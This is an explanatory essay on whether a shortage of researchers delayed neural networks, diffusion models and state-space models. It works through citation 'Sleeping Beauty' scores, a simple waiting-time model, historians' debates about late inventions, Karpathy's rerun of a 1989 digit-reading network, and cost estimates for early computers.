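# Did researcher neglect delay neural networks, diffusion models and state-space models?

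## Three machine-learning ideas and the years each waited

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers published several of its central methods, largely left them alone for years or decades, and then quickly adopted them. Neural networks went out of favour in the mid-1990s and came back in 2012. Diffusion models, which underpin image generators such as Stable Diffusion, appeared in 2015 and drew little attention until 2020. State-space models come from control theory, where engineers have used them since about 1960, but they became competitive for processing text only in the early 2020s.

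An idea's dormancy is the time between its first publication and its wide adoption, whatever the cause. Its take-off is the point at which its results lead many researchers to adopt it within a year or two. People who study these cases disagree about whether more researchers would have shortened the dormancies.

The list of such ideas could be longer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) lists long short-term memory (a 1997 network for ordered data) and Q-learning (a 1992 method of learning by trial and error) among the mainstays that researchers "rediscovered" after a long quiet period. The three cases here are useful to compare because they differ in how long each idea waited and in what was missing.

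### How a program learns from examples

Suppose a device must react when its owner says "Alexa". The microphone records roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that turns those numbers into a reliable yes or no. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain machine learning. The programmer writes a flexible program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program does well on a collection of recorded examples, called the dataset. Once the parameters are fixed, the program is called a model.

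Adjusting a model's parameters requires a measure of error, called a loss function, which is high when the model's answers are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a parameter w becomes w − η × (∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

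Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x. Its only training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6. The prediction rises to 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64. Training a large model repeats this for millions or billions of parameters over many examples.

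A neural network is a model made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs, and the weights are the model's parameters. The neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer feeding the next. A network that reads handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

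Adding layers made networks more capable but harder to train, because changing a weight in the middle affects everything after it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the field, describes the remedy, backpropagation. The method starts from the error at the last layer, computes how the error changes with each weight there, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work back one layer at a time. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier.

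### What training consumes

Training requires calculation, which researchers call compute and measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The amount of compute grows with the size of the network and the number of examples, because training passes every example through the network and corrects every parameter.

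A machine's speed is the number of such operations it performs per second. Zhang and colleagues estimate roughly ten million for an Intel processor of 1990 and a trillion for an Nvidia processor of 2010. At those rates, the earlier chip would have needed about ten weeks to do one minute of the later chip's work. The two chips are different kinds of product, so the ratio overstates how much faster desktop processors became.

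The Nvidia chip is a graphics processor, or GPU. A computer's central processor carries out calculations one step at a time, whereas a GPU contains many small units that work in parallel. Manufacturers built GPUs for video games, in which different units can draw different parts of the screen. Backpropagation also splits easily into calculations that can run at the same time, so a GPU trains a network far faster than a central processor does. Programmers needed a convenient way to give GPUs such work, and Understanding AI credits Nvidia's CUDA platform, announced in 2006, with providing it.

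Datasets are used to test models as well as to train them. A fair test uses examples that the model did not see in training, because a model can memorise its training data and still fail on anything new. When many groups test their models on the same examples and compare scores, the dataset becomes a benchmark. This happened to Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li assembled as a doctoral student. Li's later dataset, ImageNet, held 14 million images, and an annual contest used a smaller version of it. Benchmarks matter to the history of dormant ideas because other researchers find it hard to dismiss a large jump in a shared score.

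### Models that generate and models that read in order

The digit reader above sorts its inputs into categories, whereas a generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data in quality and variety. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) explains the task with an image of only two grey pixels. The two brightness values can be plotted as a point on a flat sheet, and a large collection of such images forms clusters of points. The density of these points can be drawn as the height of a surface over the sheet. Generating an image means picking a new point at random, favouring places where the surface is higher. For a photograph of a million pixels, the same problem has a million dimensions, and the shape of the surface is extremely hard to learn. A diffusion model learns it indirectly, by adding noise to training images step by step and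 training a neural network to undo the steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a picture.

A sequence model handles data whose order matters, such as text, speech or DNA. Nearly all recent large language models use the Transformer, a design published in 2017. Its core operation, attention, relates the elements of a sequence to one another directly, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the sequence's length. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the computation. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier elements, called the state, and updates it at each new element, so doubling the length roughly doubles the computation. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) explains that a Transformer needs more computation because it keeps the whole context, while a model with a fixed state needs less but is only as good as its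 compression of the past.

### The dates

The table gives the chronology of each case. The figures in the last column depend on where one starts and stops the clock.

| Idea | First publication | Years of low interest | Result that ended them | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Late 1950s, with one layer; revival in 1986 with backpropagation | Mid-1990s to 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | More than 50 from the first networks; 26 from the 1986 revival; about 17 of low interest |
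| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 to 2020 | A diffusion model with high-quality images, 2020 | 5 |
| State-space models | 1960, in control theory | 1960 to about 2020, as components of deep networks | Working deep versions, 2020 to 2021; Mamba, December 2023 | About 60 to the first deep versions; 63 to Mamba |

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network, in the late 1950s, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the news publication Transformer. The half-century that followed is the longest wait one could count for neural networks, but it is the least informative because it included periods of enthusiasm. The field grew quickly after 1986, and by the mid-1990s banks were using a neural network to read cheques, before the decline that needs explaining.

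Accounts disagree about when the decline ended. Zhang and colleagues say research languished from around 1995 to 2005. A passage quoted in *The big deal about neural networks* (2016) dates the return to after 2010. The writer of the Understanding AI history took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in 2008 and came away with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. The earlier date may suit specialists who had resumed work by then. For adoption by the wider field, 2012 is the better marker, because AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin that year.

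Diffusion models have the clearest dates of the three. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used it to produce images good enough to attract the field. Dieleman, in *Perspectives on diffusion*, also treats the second paper, published five years after the first, as the blueprint of modern diffusion models. The start date is still a choice, because Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Diffusion models*, places the theoretical foundations in the 1980s, which would stretch the interval to more than thirty years. But that earlier mathematics was not a working image generator, so 2015 is the fairer start for a question about machine-learning research.

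The equations behind state-space models were never neglected in their home field. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, traces them to a 1960 paper by Kalman and notes their use in control theory, signal processing and economics. Only their use inside deep networks came late, and for much of the sixty years after Kalman's paper there were no deep networks to put them in. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) presented an efficient version. Several groups then worked on the problem, and Mamba matched Transformers on language about two years later. The sixty-three years between Kalman's paper and Mamba should therefore not be read as sixty-three years of missed opportunity.

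These dates also limit how much delay a lack of researchers could have caused. "Delay by neglect" here means the part of a dormancy that more researchers would have removed, so it cannot be longer than the dormancy itself. It is between zero and five years for diffusion models, counted from 2015, and between zero and 26 years for neural networks, counted from the 1986 revival.

### The question and the two answers

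Would more researchers on these ideas, in the years when few people worked on them, have brought take-off forward?

Neglect may have caused much of the delay, if the ideas could have worked with the resources available at the time and too few people were trying to make them work. Alternatively, the ideas may have had to wait for computing power, data, software or results from other fields, in which case extra researchers could have done little until those arrived.

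Neglect here means that fewer people worked on an idea than its value, as later known, would have justified. All three ideas may have been neglected at some point, but that would not show that neglect delayed them. Few people may have worked on neural networks in 2000 because the computers of the time gave poor results. Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher, argues strongly in *Nature of progress in deep learning* that computing infrastructure and software put an upper bound on progress for decades.

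Missing techniques make it harder to separate neglect from true obstacles. An enabling trick is a method, discovered through research on an idea, that makes the idea competitive, such as a new loss function or a better way to set the starting parameters. State-space models needed something of this kind. Gu and colleagues wrote that such models had not been applicable to deep learning "for concrete theoretical reasons", and they largely contributed a way to compute the models efficiently and without numerical breakdown. Like a missing chip, a missing trick is a true obstacle. But more people working on the idea might have found the trick sooner, whereas more neural-network researchers in 1995 would not have produced the GPUs of 2010.

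The cause of the delays matters in practice because AI systems can now do research too. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) presents a system that generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The same team, working with Anthropic, reports far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If neglect caused the historical delays, a large population of AI researchers could quickly find the good ideas among those neglected today, but if the delays came from missing inputs, these researchers would soon be held up by whatever inputs are missing now.

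Economic models of automated research contain a version of this disagreement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models progress in AI software when cognitive labour grows but computing power for experiments stays fixed. The result depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power, which ρ measures in a standard formula for the pace of progress, (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). Here L is labour and K is computing power, both equal to 1 today. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, even unlimited labour cannot push the pace above 2^(−1/ρ).

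At ρ = −0.2 that ceiling is 32 times the present pace, which agrees with the factor of about 30 that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At ρ = −1 it is only twice the present pace. So with a shortage of computing power, the pace could still increase greatly or hardly at all, depending on ρ, and the post quotes the research group Epoch as saying that no good estimate of ρ exists. The three dormant periods cannot be used to estimate it, partly because the formula does not account for missing data or for a trick that nobody has thought of. They are still useful for asking what researchers lacked and whether more researchers would have helped.

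## What would show that neglect delayed a discovery

Nobody can observe what extra researchers would have done, so evidence that neglect delayed an idea has to come from what researchers at the time had available, what they tried, and how long such work usually takes. The length of the wait is the easiest part to document, but it proves very little on its own.

### Long waits without a known cause

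People who study citations call a paper a Sleeping Beauty if hardly anyone cites it for years and then many researchers suddenly do. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised a score for how strongly a paper fits this pattern. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divide the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by one, if there were none), then add up the results. A paper whose yearly citations climb steadily from zero to ten over ten years scores 0, while a paper with no citations until ten years after publication, when it gets ten, scores 45.

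The scores of 22 million papers formed a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleepers, so some dormancy is normal in science.

We can't infer the cause of late recognition from the score. Chance can produce the same pattern that Stent linked to "premature discovery" in 1972, as described in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019). *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who cite some recent papers and copy the rest of their references from other people's lists. One simulated paper went almost unnoticed for ten years and then collected citations at a growing rate, even though the simulation included no missing technology and no change of opinion about the paper.

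### Inputs, tricks and neglect

When a wait has a cause, it matters whether people working on the idea could have supplied what was missing. Inputs such as computing power and data come from outside that work. For example, navies began to signal with flags only in the late 1700s, although flags are simple and the military need was obvious. Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, explains in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that officers needed telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance. More people thinking about flags would not have supplied the telescopes.

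Neglect may have delayed an idea that needed a technical trick to become practical, because more people working on the idea might have found the trick sooner. State-space models, for example, needed an efficient method of computation.

Neglect can also occur without delaying a discovery. Few people worked on Charles Babbage's designs for a computer, though computers turned out to be worth an enormous effort. But Crawford argues in another Roots of Progress essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, that engineers could never have built Babbage's machine with the technology of the day. If so, neglect caused little or none of the idea's long dormancy.

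The flying shuttle, a weaving device invented in 1733, may be the opposite case. The Roots of Progress's list of inventions that seem to have come late includes an analysis by Anton Howes, who found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to an earlier shuttle. If Howes is right, the shuttle came late only because nobody had tried to make one.

### The four premises

For neglect to have delayed an idea, four things must be true:

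1. The inputs existed earlier.
2. Researchers could have found the missing tricks at that time.
3. Few people were looking.
4. Extra people would have worked on the right idea, and others would have believed their results.

Whether the inputs existed is the easiest of these conditions to check. In a period test, researchers run a later successful method using only the machines and data of an earlier date, or estimate how long it would have taken with them. If a network from 2012 could have been trained in a month on a computer from 2002, enough computing power existed in 2002.

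A period test makes the discovery look easier than it was, because the person running the test already knows which design to use. A researcher of the time would have had to try many. If the winning run takes a week and finding it takes a hundred such runs, the search takes almost two years on one machine. The later design may also use tricks that nobody knew in the earlier year. In that case, a successful test shows that the inputs were sufficient for someone who knew the tricks, but not whether anyone could have found them at the time.

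Neglect is a more likely explanation for a trick's late discovery if the trick uses old mathematics and helps in small experiments, because nothing obvious prevented people from finding it earlier. The case for neglect is stronger if someone published the trick early and nobody took it up. A late discovery is weak evidence of neglect if the trick depends on a recent result from another field, or helps only in networks too large for the computers of the time. Near-simultaneous discovery by separate groups can also suggest that something the trick required had just become available.

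Counts of papers or grants can establish that few people worked on an idea, but people may have left because the results were poor. Whether this defeats the claim that neglect caused the delay depends on why the results were poor. If the computers were too slow, the people who left would have failed even if they had stayed, and the delay came from a lack of computing power rather than from neglect.

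If the results were poor because researchers hadn't yet found a trick, people leaving the field made it less likely that anyone would find it, which kept the results poor and kept others away. More researchers could have ended that cycle, even if each person who left had good reason to. The objection still has some force, because people who knew the field and left presumably thought their chances were low, and their judgement is evidence of how hard the trick was to find.

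The order of events can help separate these possibilities. If researchers drifted away from an idea while its results were still improving, they more likely left because of fashion or funding than because the idea had failed. If large, well-funded teams tried the idea and gave up, a shortage of researchers probably wasn't what delayed it.

The last premise is easy to overlook because everyone now knows which idea deserved the extra people. Researchers at the time had many unpopular ideas to choose from, most of which came to nothing. Researchers also don't always adopt a good result when it appears. In the physics literature, Ke and colleagues found that the papers with the highest scores fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. One of them is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete.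 Ke and colleagues infer that a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when well-known scientists introduce it. More researchers might therefore have produced a result earlier without others adopting it any sooner.

### A model of the wait

A simple model shows how much each premise matters. Suppose the last input arrives t₀ years after the idea's first publication. From then on n people work on the idea, and each has the same small chance r per year of producing the result that wins others over. If they work independently their chances add, so the group succeeds at a rate of rn per year and waits 1/(rn) years on average. The expected dormancy is

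t₀ + 1/(rn).

Economists use the same arithmetic for patent races. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes a version in which a firm's chance of making the discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−ρt). The rate ρ depends on how much the firm invests, and the rates of competing firms add together.

The premise about inputs concerns t₀, and the premise about tricks concerns r. The number of people looking is n, and the last premise concerns how much n would actually have risen if more researchers had entered the field.

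Suppose ten people were working on a problem, every input was available from the start, and the wait for the discovery was five years. Then t₀ is 0 and 1/(10r) is 5, so r is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of success per person per year. With thirty people, the expected wait would have been 1/(0.02 × 30), or 1.7 years, a saving of 3.3 years. A hundred people would have saved 4.5 years. An estimate of how long neglect delayed a discovery therefore means little unless it specifies how many more researchers there would have been without the neglect.

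Suppose instead that four of the five years passed before the last input was available. The ten researchers then needed only one year, so r is 0.1, and thirty would have needed a third of a year. Tripling their number would have saved 0.7 years, and no number of researchers could have saved more than one. The length of the dormancy and the number of researchers are the same in both cases, but the delay caused by neglect differs by a factor of five. The date of the last input therefore matters at least as much as the number of researchers.

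### When extra people repeat each other's work

It is optimistic to assume that researchers' chances of making a discovery add up. The economist Phil Trammell points out that two teams who write the same paper have achieved little more than one. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

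Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, derive a penalty from a model of N researchers. Each researcher has a whole-number level of knowledge and takes turns at random times, on average once per unit of time. A researcher at the highest level in the community uses the turn to make a discovery and moves up by one. Anyone else uses it to learn and jumps to the highest level.

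Just after a discovery, only one researcher is at the front, so the next turn almost certainly goes to someone who has to catch up. Each such turn adds a person to the front, until someone already there gets a turn and makes the next discovery. With N researchers, this takes a number of turns proportional to √N. The community takes N turns per unit of time, so its knowledge advances at a speed of about √(2N/π), and quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles that speed.

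The square root is the best case within this family of models, because everyone always knows who is ahead. Nunn and colleagues also study researchers who know nobody's level, not even their own, and who choose at random between trying something new and learning from a random colleague. If they choose each equally often, a lone researcher advances by 0.5 levels per unit of time, a pair by 0.72, and a community of any size by at most about 1.36.

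If the waiting time is inversely proportional to √n instead of n, tripling the number of people divides the wait by √3, or about 1.7. A five-year wait then falls to 2.9 years instead of 1.7 years, and cutting it to 1.7 years would take ninety people.

The table compares these cases, each starting from a five-year wait with ten people. In the last row, which applies the fourth premise, twenty people join the field but only five of them choose the right idea.

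| Assumption | Expected wait after tripling the field (years) | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs present, chances add | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| All inputs present, square root of n | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Last input after four years, chances add | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Last input after four years, square root of n | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| All inputs present, chances add, five of twenty newcomers choose the right idea | 3.3 | 1.7 |

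The square root probably understates how much extra researchers would speed up work on a neglected idea. The model assumes that researchers follow a single sequence of steps and have to learn every one, whereas people looking for one missing technique can test different guesses at the same time. Ten people can also avoid repeating one another's work more easily than ten thousand can. Nunn and colleagues cite a finding by Chu and Evans that progress per researcher is slower in fields with more researchers, even when the fields are equally mature. Progress per researcher should therefore be relatively fast in a nearly empty field. Trammell likewise thinks that a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work.

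Some steps, though, have to happen in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Machine learning experiments also have to run in sequence when the design of each depends on the result of the last. If these sequential steps take s years, the expected dormancy becomes t₀ + s + 1/(rn), and extra people shorten only the last term. An s of a year or two would hardly matter in the history of neural networks, but it would be a large part of the five-year dormancy of diffusion models.

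The model also oversimplifies by treating t₀ as a sharp date and r as a constant. Faster computers gradually raise r by letting each researcher try more designs in a year, and in the formula doubling r has the same effect as doubling n. More computing power could therefore have shortened a wait even where the old machines were just good enough. Failed attempts may also raise r by ruling out dead ends, or they may reveal that it was lower than anyone had thought.

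### What a single wait can prove

The formula gives an average, but individual waits vary widely. If the average is five years, the chance of waiting more than five years is 37%. With thirty people and an average of 1.7 years, the chance is still 5%. So out of a hundred ideas with thirty people working on each, about five would take more than five years through bad luck alone. A historian looking for neglected ideas would probably pick out those five.

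The same calculation can estimate the average wait from a single observed one. If that wait was five years, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 1.4 to 200 years. Only 2.5% of waits would last five years or longer if the average were 1.4 years, and only 2.5% would end within five years if it were 200. For ten researchers with all their inputs in place, this range corresponds to a yearly chance of success per person from 7% down to 0.05%.

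Adding more cases narrows the interval slowly. Ten waits with a mean of five years would narrow it to between 2.9 and 10.4 years, but only if all ten ideas were equally hard, which is unlikely. The dates of three cases as different as neural networks, diffusion models and state-space models cannot show whether neglect delayed them, so the argument has to rest on the details of what was missing in each case.

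### Ideas behind their time

Historians of technology have had a similar debate about much older inventions. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok named the disputed cases "ideas behind their time", meaning ideas that people could have discovered much earlier but did not. By contrast, Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter was ahead of its time, and the telephone, which several people invented at once, was of its time.

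Tabarrok's examples include the randomised trial, which Aristotle or one of his students might conceivably have proposed, and "bullet time", the film effect that *The Matrix* made famous in 1999. Bullet time needs only several cameras that fire together from different angles. Tabarrok suggests that such ideas may be harder to discover because people ask why, if the idea is so good, nobody has done it before. A researcher who revived an old idea with old equipment could not answer that question as easily as someone whose idea depends on a new machine, which is a further reason to doubt that others would have believed the result.

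Crawford thinks that people are often too quick to claim that neglect delayed a discovery. One example is the aeolipile, a small turbine spun by steam, which Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. It produced far too little turning force for practical work, and one analysis that Crawford cites puts the turning force of James Watt's engine at a quarter of a million times greater. Yet some people conclude from the aeolipile that the Romans had a steam engine and failed to use it.

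Crawford suspected this before finding the figure, because Thomas Newcomen and Watt were clever people working hard on the problem, and they would hardly have built large, complicated piston engines if a table-top turbine could do the job. An invention like the aeolipile can work but perform too poorly to be useful. The same may be true of a machine-learning method that works on tiny images but loses to its rivals on a shared benchmark.

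Crawford's best example of something that could not have come earlier is the electronic computer. Economic and military demand for fast calculation was strong. Several teams had already built machines, and the Harvard Mark I, which used electromechanical relays, was reasonably well known. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. The speedup came from an identifiable input, the vacuum tube. Crawford concludes that nobody could have made a practical computer before the invention of the vacuum-tube amplifier in 1907.

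Even this evidence leaves 38 years between the vacuum tube and the computer. ENIAC needed more than 17,000 tubes, and earlier tubes may have been too unreliable for that. Crawford is less sure of this point, and allows that after 1907 engineers may have lacked only a key insight. In the model, the history sets a lower bound on t₀ but is much weaker evidence of how many of the remaining years extra engineers could have saved.

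Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has more to prove. Crawford asks them to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail can be essential. Crawford's own analysis of the bicycle described its earliest ancestor as a wooden machine with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. Nick Szabo then pointed out that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been necessary to reduce friction. For a neural network, this means checking memory, software, and the size and labelling of the dataset, as well as processor speed.

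Crawford does not find moderate gaps surprising, because ideas take time to spread, inventors have to find time and money, and experiments fail. A gap of a decade or more between an enabling technology and a product is ordinary, as is one of two or three decades if the enabler was a scientific discovery. In the later essay, Crawford could not think of any gap this account fails to explain. A reader replied that one could explain any delay by social circumstances, which would make the account hard to refute.

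A gap of normal length doesn't rule out neglect. Crawford lists the total amount of research effort in the field among the factors that set the length of a gap, so a gap can be normal for the number of people working even if more people would have shortened it. The five years between the first diffusion model and the successful one are unremarkable by Crawford's standard, but neglect could account for most of them or for none.

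### Potter's survey of inventions

In 2026, the writer Brian Potter used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. He found that most could not have, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two*.

Tabarrok finds this reassuring because it means most useful technologies arrive quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible flight was in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late when judged the same way. Tabarrok adds that closer study has sometimes revealed a missing precursor, and that ideas that really could have come much earlier are rare.

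For machine learning, the main difficulty is that the timescales are short. Tabarrok considers the Wright brothers only slightly late, though they flew about fifteen years after the earliest feasible date, and that is three times as long as diffusion models lay dormant. By that standard, even the 26 years from the revival of neural networks in 1986 to AlexNet might not seem long, whether the cause was slow computers or a lack of researchers.

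The dates are uncertain too. We can't check Claude's estimates because nobody knows the true earliest date of an invention. A language model learns from written histories, which may omit an input, as Crawford's first account of the bicycle omitted the bearings. Potter has published the prompt and output for every invention, so others can examine the reasoning, but their agreement would not make a date accurate to within a few years if they relied on the same histories. A ten-year error hardly matters for an invention that came centuries late, but in a five-year gap it could move the last input from before the first publication to after the take-off, reversing the answer. Machine learning allows more precise dating because manufacturers recorded the speed and price of each year's processors and researchers can still run the old programs.

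## Whether the computers and data of the 1990s could have supported deep learning

In 2022 Karpathy tested how much the techniques of that year could have improved a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built at Bell Labs in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. He kept the network at its original size.

### Modern techniques on a 1989 network

LeCun's convolutional network slid small grids of weights, called filters, across each image, using the same weights at every position. A filter that detects a vertical stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere, so the network needed only 9,760 parameters, far fewer than if it had used separate weights at each position. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 grey images, each 16 pixels square.

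The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and guessed at a few details that the 1989 paper left vague. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the Sun workstation. His network misclassified 82 of the 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original, so the substitute digits may have been slightly easier.

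Karpathy then added modern techniques in stages. He changed the loss function to cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the right digit a low probability. He replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Next he shifted the training images at random by up to a pixel to make the data more varied. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and switched to a simpler kind of neuron called a rectified unit.

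The table's last column scales the original three days in proportion to the number of images each version processed, ignoring any extra work per image.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test mistakes | Days on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 7,291 | 23 | 87 | 3 |
| AdamW as well | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3 |
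| Shifted images as well | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 8 |
| Dropout and rectified units as well | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 10 |
| 1989 network with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 89 |

Chance alone would move a count of 82 by about nine in either direction, so the first two changes may have had no effect. The fall from 82 to 32 is too large to be due to chance, although Karpathy seems to have judged each change on the same test images, which makes the final figure look slightly better than it should. LeCun's group could have made this improvement, since Karpathy estimates that the longer training would have taken almost 12 days on the Sun workstation.

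More data also helped. With about seven times as many images, the network made 54 mistakes without modern techniques and 24 with them. Karpathy describes the larger dataset as an effective way to improve performance in 1989, although the images would have needed labelling. But his run also made 100 passes through the larger set, so the network processed thirty times as many images as the original did, which would have taken the Sun workstation three months.

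After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature vision transformer of similar size but could not get it to match the convolutional network. He notes that several well-known later techniques become relevant only in much larger networks. He writes that if he were transported to 1989, he would have been "upper-bounded in my ability to further improve the system without a bigger computer."

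The experiment offers evidence both for and against the view that neglect delayed neural networks. A few techniques that ran on a 1989 workstation would have removed about 60% of the network's mistakes, and more researchers might have found some of those techniques. But they would have improved a product that banks were already using when neural networks went out of fashion. According to Understanding AI, LeCun and others ran into trouble when they tried larger and more complex images. For neural networks to take off earlier, researchers needed good results on such images, and a network of 10,000 parameters is far too small for that.

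### Claims about the 1970s and 1980s

Some people think the machines were ready much earlier. In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll trained a transformer on a PDP-11, one of a line of minicomputers that Digital Equipment Corporation launched in 1970. The transformer has one layer and 1,216 parameters and fits into 32 kilobytes of memory. It learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits after 5.5 minutes of training.

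The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours. Setting a separate learning rate for each part of the network cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours. The final version uses hand-written machine instructions, does arithmetic with whole numbers instead of fractions, and looks up stored values instead of computing the exponential function. It also leaves out parts that most transformers have, such as the feed-forward layers that process each element after attention.

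Reversing digits suits attention unusually well because the network has to learn only where each digit goes, whatever the digit is. The program can also generate unlimited examples. As Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* points out, an ordinary program can do the same job easily. A useful language model, by contrast, has to store facts about thousands of words and learn them from text that somebody has collected. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, had 124 million parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the PDP-11 could train in this way.

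The project shows that training a transformer doesn't require modern chips or high-precision arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about what people in the 1970s could have done, because dbrll knew the design in advance and worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer first. The machine, a PDP-11/34A, dates from the second half of that decade.

The programmer has since argued in an online discussion that the bottleneck was always ideas, not hardware. One supporting estimate is that a four-processor Cray X-MP, a supercomputer of 1984, could have trained a language model of 7 to 10 million parameters in about six months. At a billion floating-point operations a second, the machine would have performed 1.6 × 10^16 operations in that time. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word, so this would have been enough to train a model of 8 million parameters on about 300 million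 words. The calculation is plausible, but the machine cost around $15 million, and the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of computer-readable English at the time, held only one million words.

Another forum estimate concerns TD-Gammon, a network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained in the early 1990s to play backgammon at a high standard by having it play against itself. Training it took about 2 × 10^13 FLOP. A contributor to a discussion of neural network history assumed that one dollar bought a million operations per second in 1970, and concluded that $10,000 of hardware could have trained TD-Gammon in about a day.

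The calculation is wrong even if we accept its price of $1 for each million operations a second. At that price, $10,000 would buy 10^10 operations a second, and the training would take about half an hour. The price itself is the more serious error. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, cost about $5 million and performed around ten million operations a second on well-written programs. That is $500,000 for each million operations a second, half a million times the assumed price.

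Training TD-Gammon on a CDC 7600 would have taken 2 × 10^13 / 10^7 seconds, or 23 days. If the machine lasted five years, those days would have accounted for about $60,000 of its purchase price, several times a professor's yearly salary, not counting electricity, staff or failed attempts. In 1970, $10,000 bought roughly a basic PDP-11, which had no circuits for fractional arithmetic. Even if software had let it do ten thousand such operations a second, the training would have taken more than sixty years.

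The same contributor sketched a special-purpose machine built from magnetic cores, which were then used for computer memory. It would have updated ten thousand weights ten thousand times a second and finished the training in two or three days. No one built one, and an engineer in the discussion thought such hardware would have been unavoidably expensive. So TD-Gammon was physically possible in 1970, but only for someone who had one of the world's best computers to themselves for weeks.

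### Larger networks with the methods of the time

By the late 1990s some researchers were testing how a neural network's size and the amount of training data affected its performance. Ellis and Morgan's 1999 study, *Size matters*, varied both for a network trained on recorded speech and used to transcribe broadcast news. The network was simple even for its time, with a single hidden layer between input and output. It took in nine successive slices of sound at a time and estimated which of 54 speech sounds was present.

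Networks did better when their size and the amount of training data grew together. For a fixed training time, the best balance was about 25 training examples per parameter. Ellis and Morgan also found that, among the largest systems, doubling both the network and the data reduced errors by less than earlier doublings had.

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters P multiplied by the number of examples N. At their ratio of N = 25P, training time grows with P², so a network ten times larger needs a hundred times the calculation. A group whose computers doubled in speed every two years would have waited about 13 years for a hundredfold speedup.

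*Size matters* counts against the claim that nobody had thought of making networks bigger. The researchers measured the gain from doing so, and training time limited how large they could go. More people could have repeated the experiment on other data, such as photographs, but training time would have limited them too, since they had the same machines.

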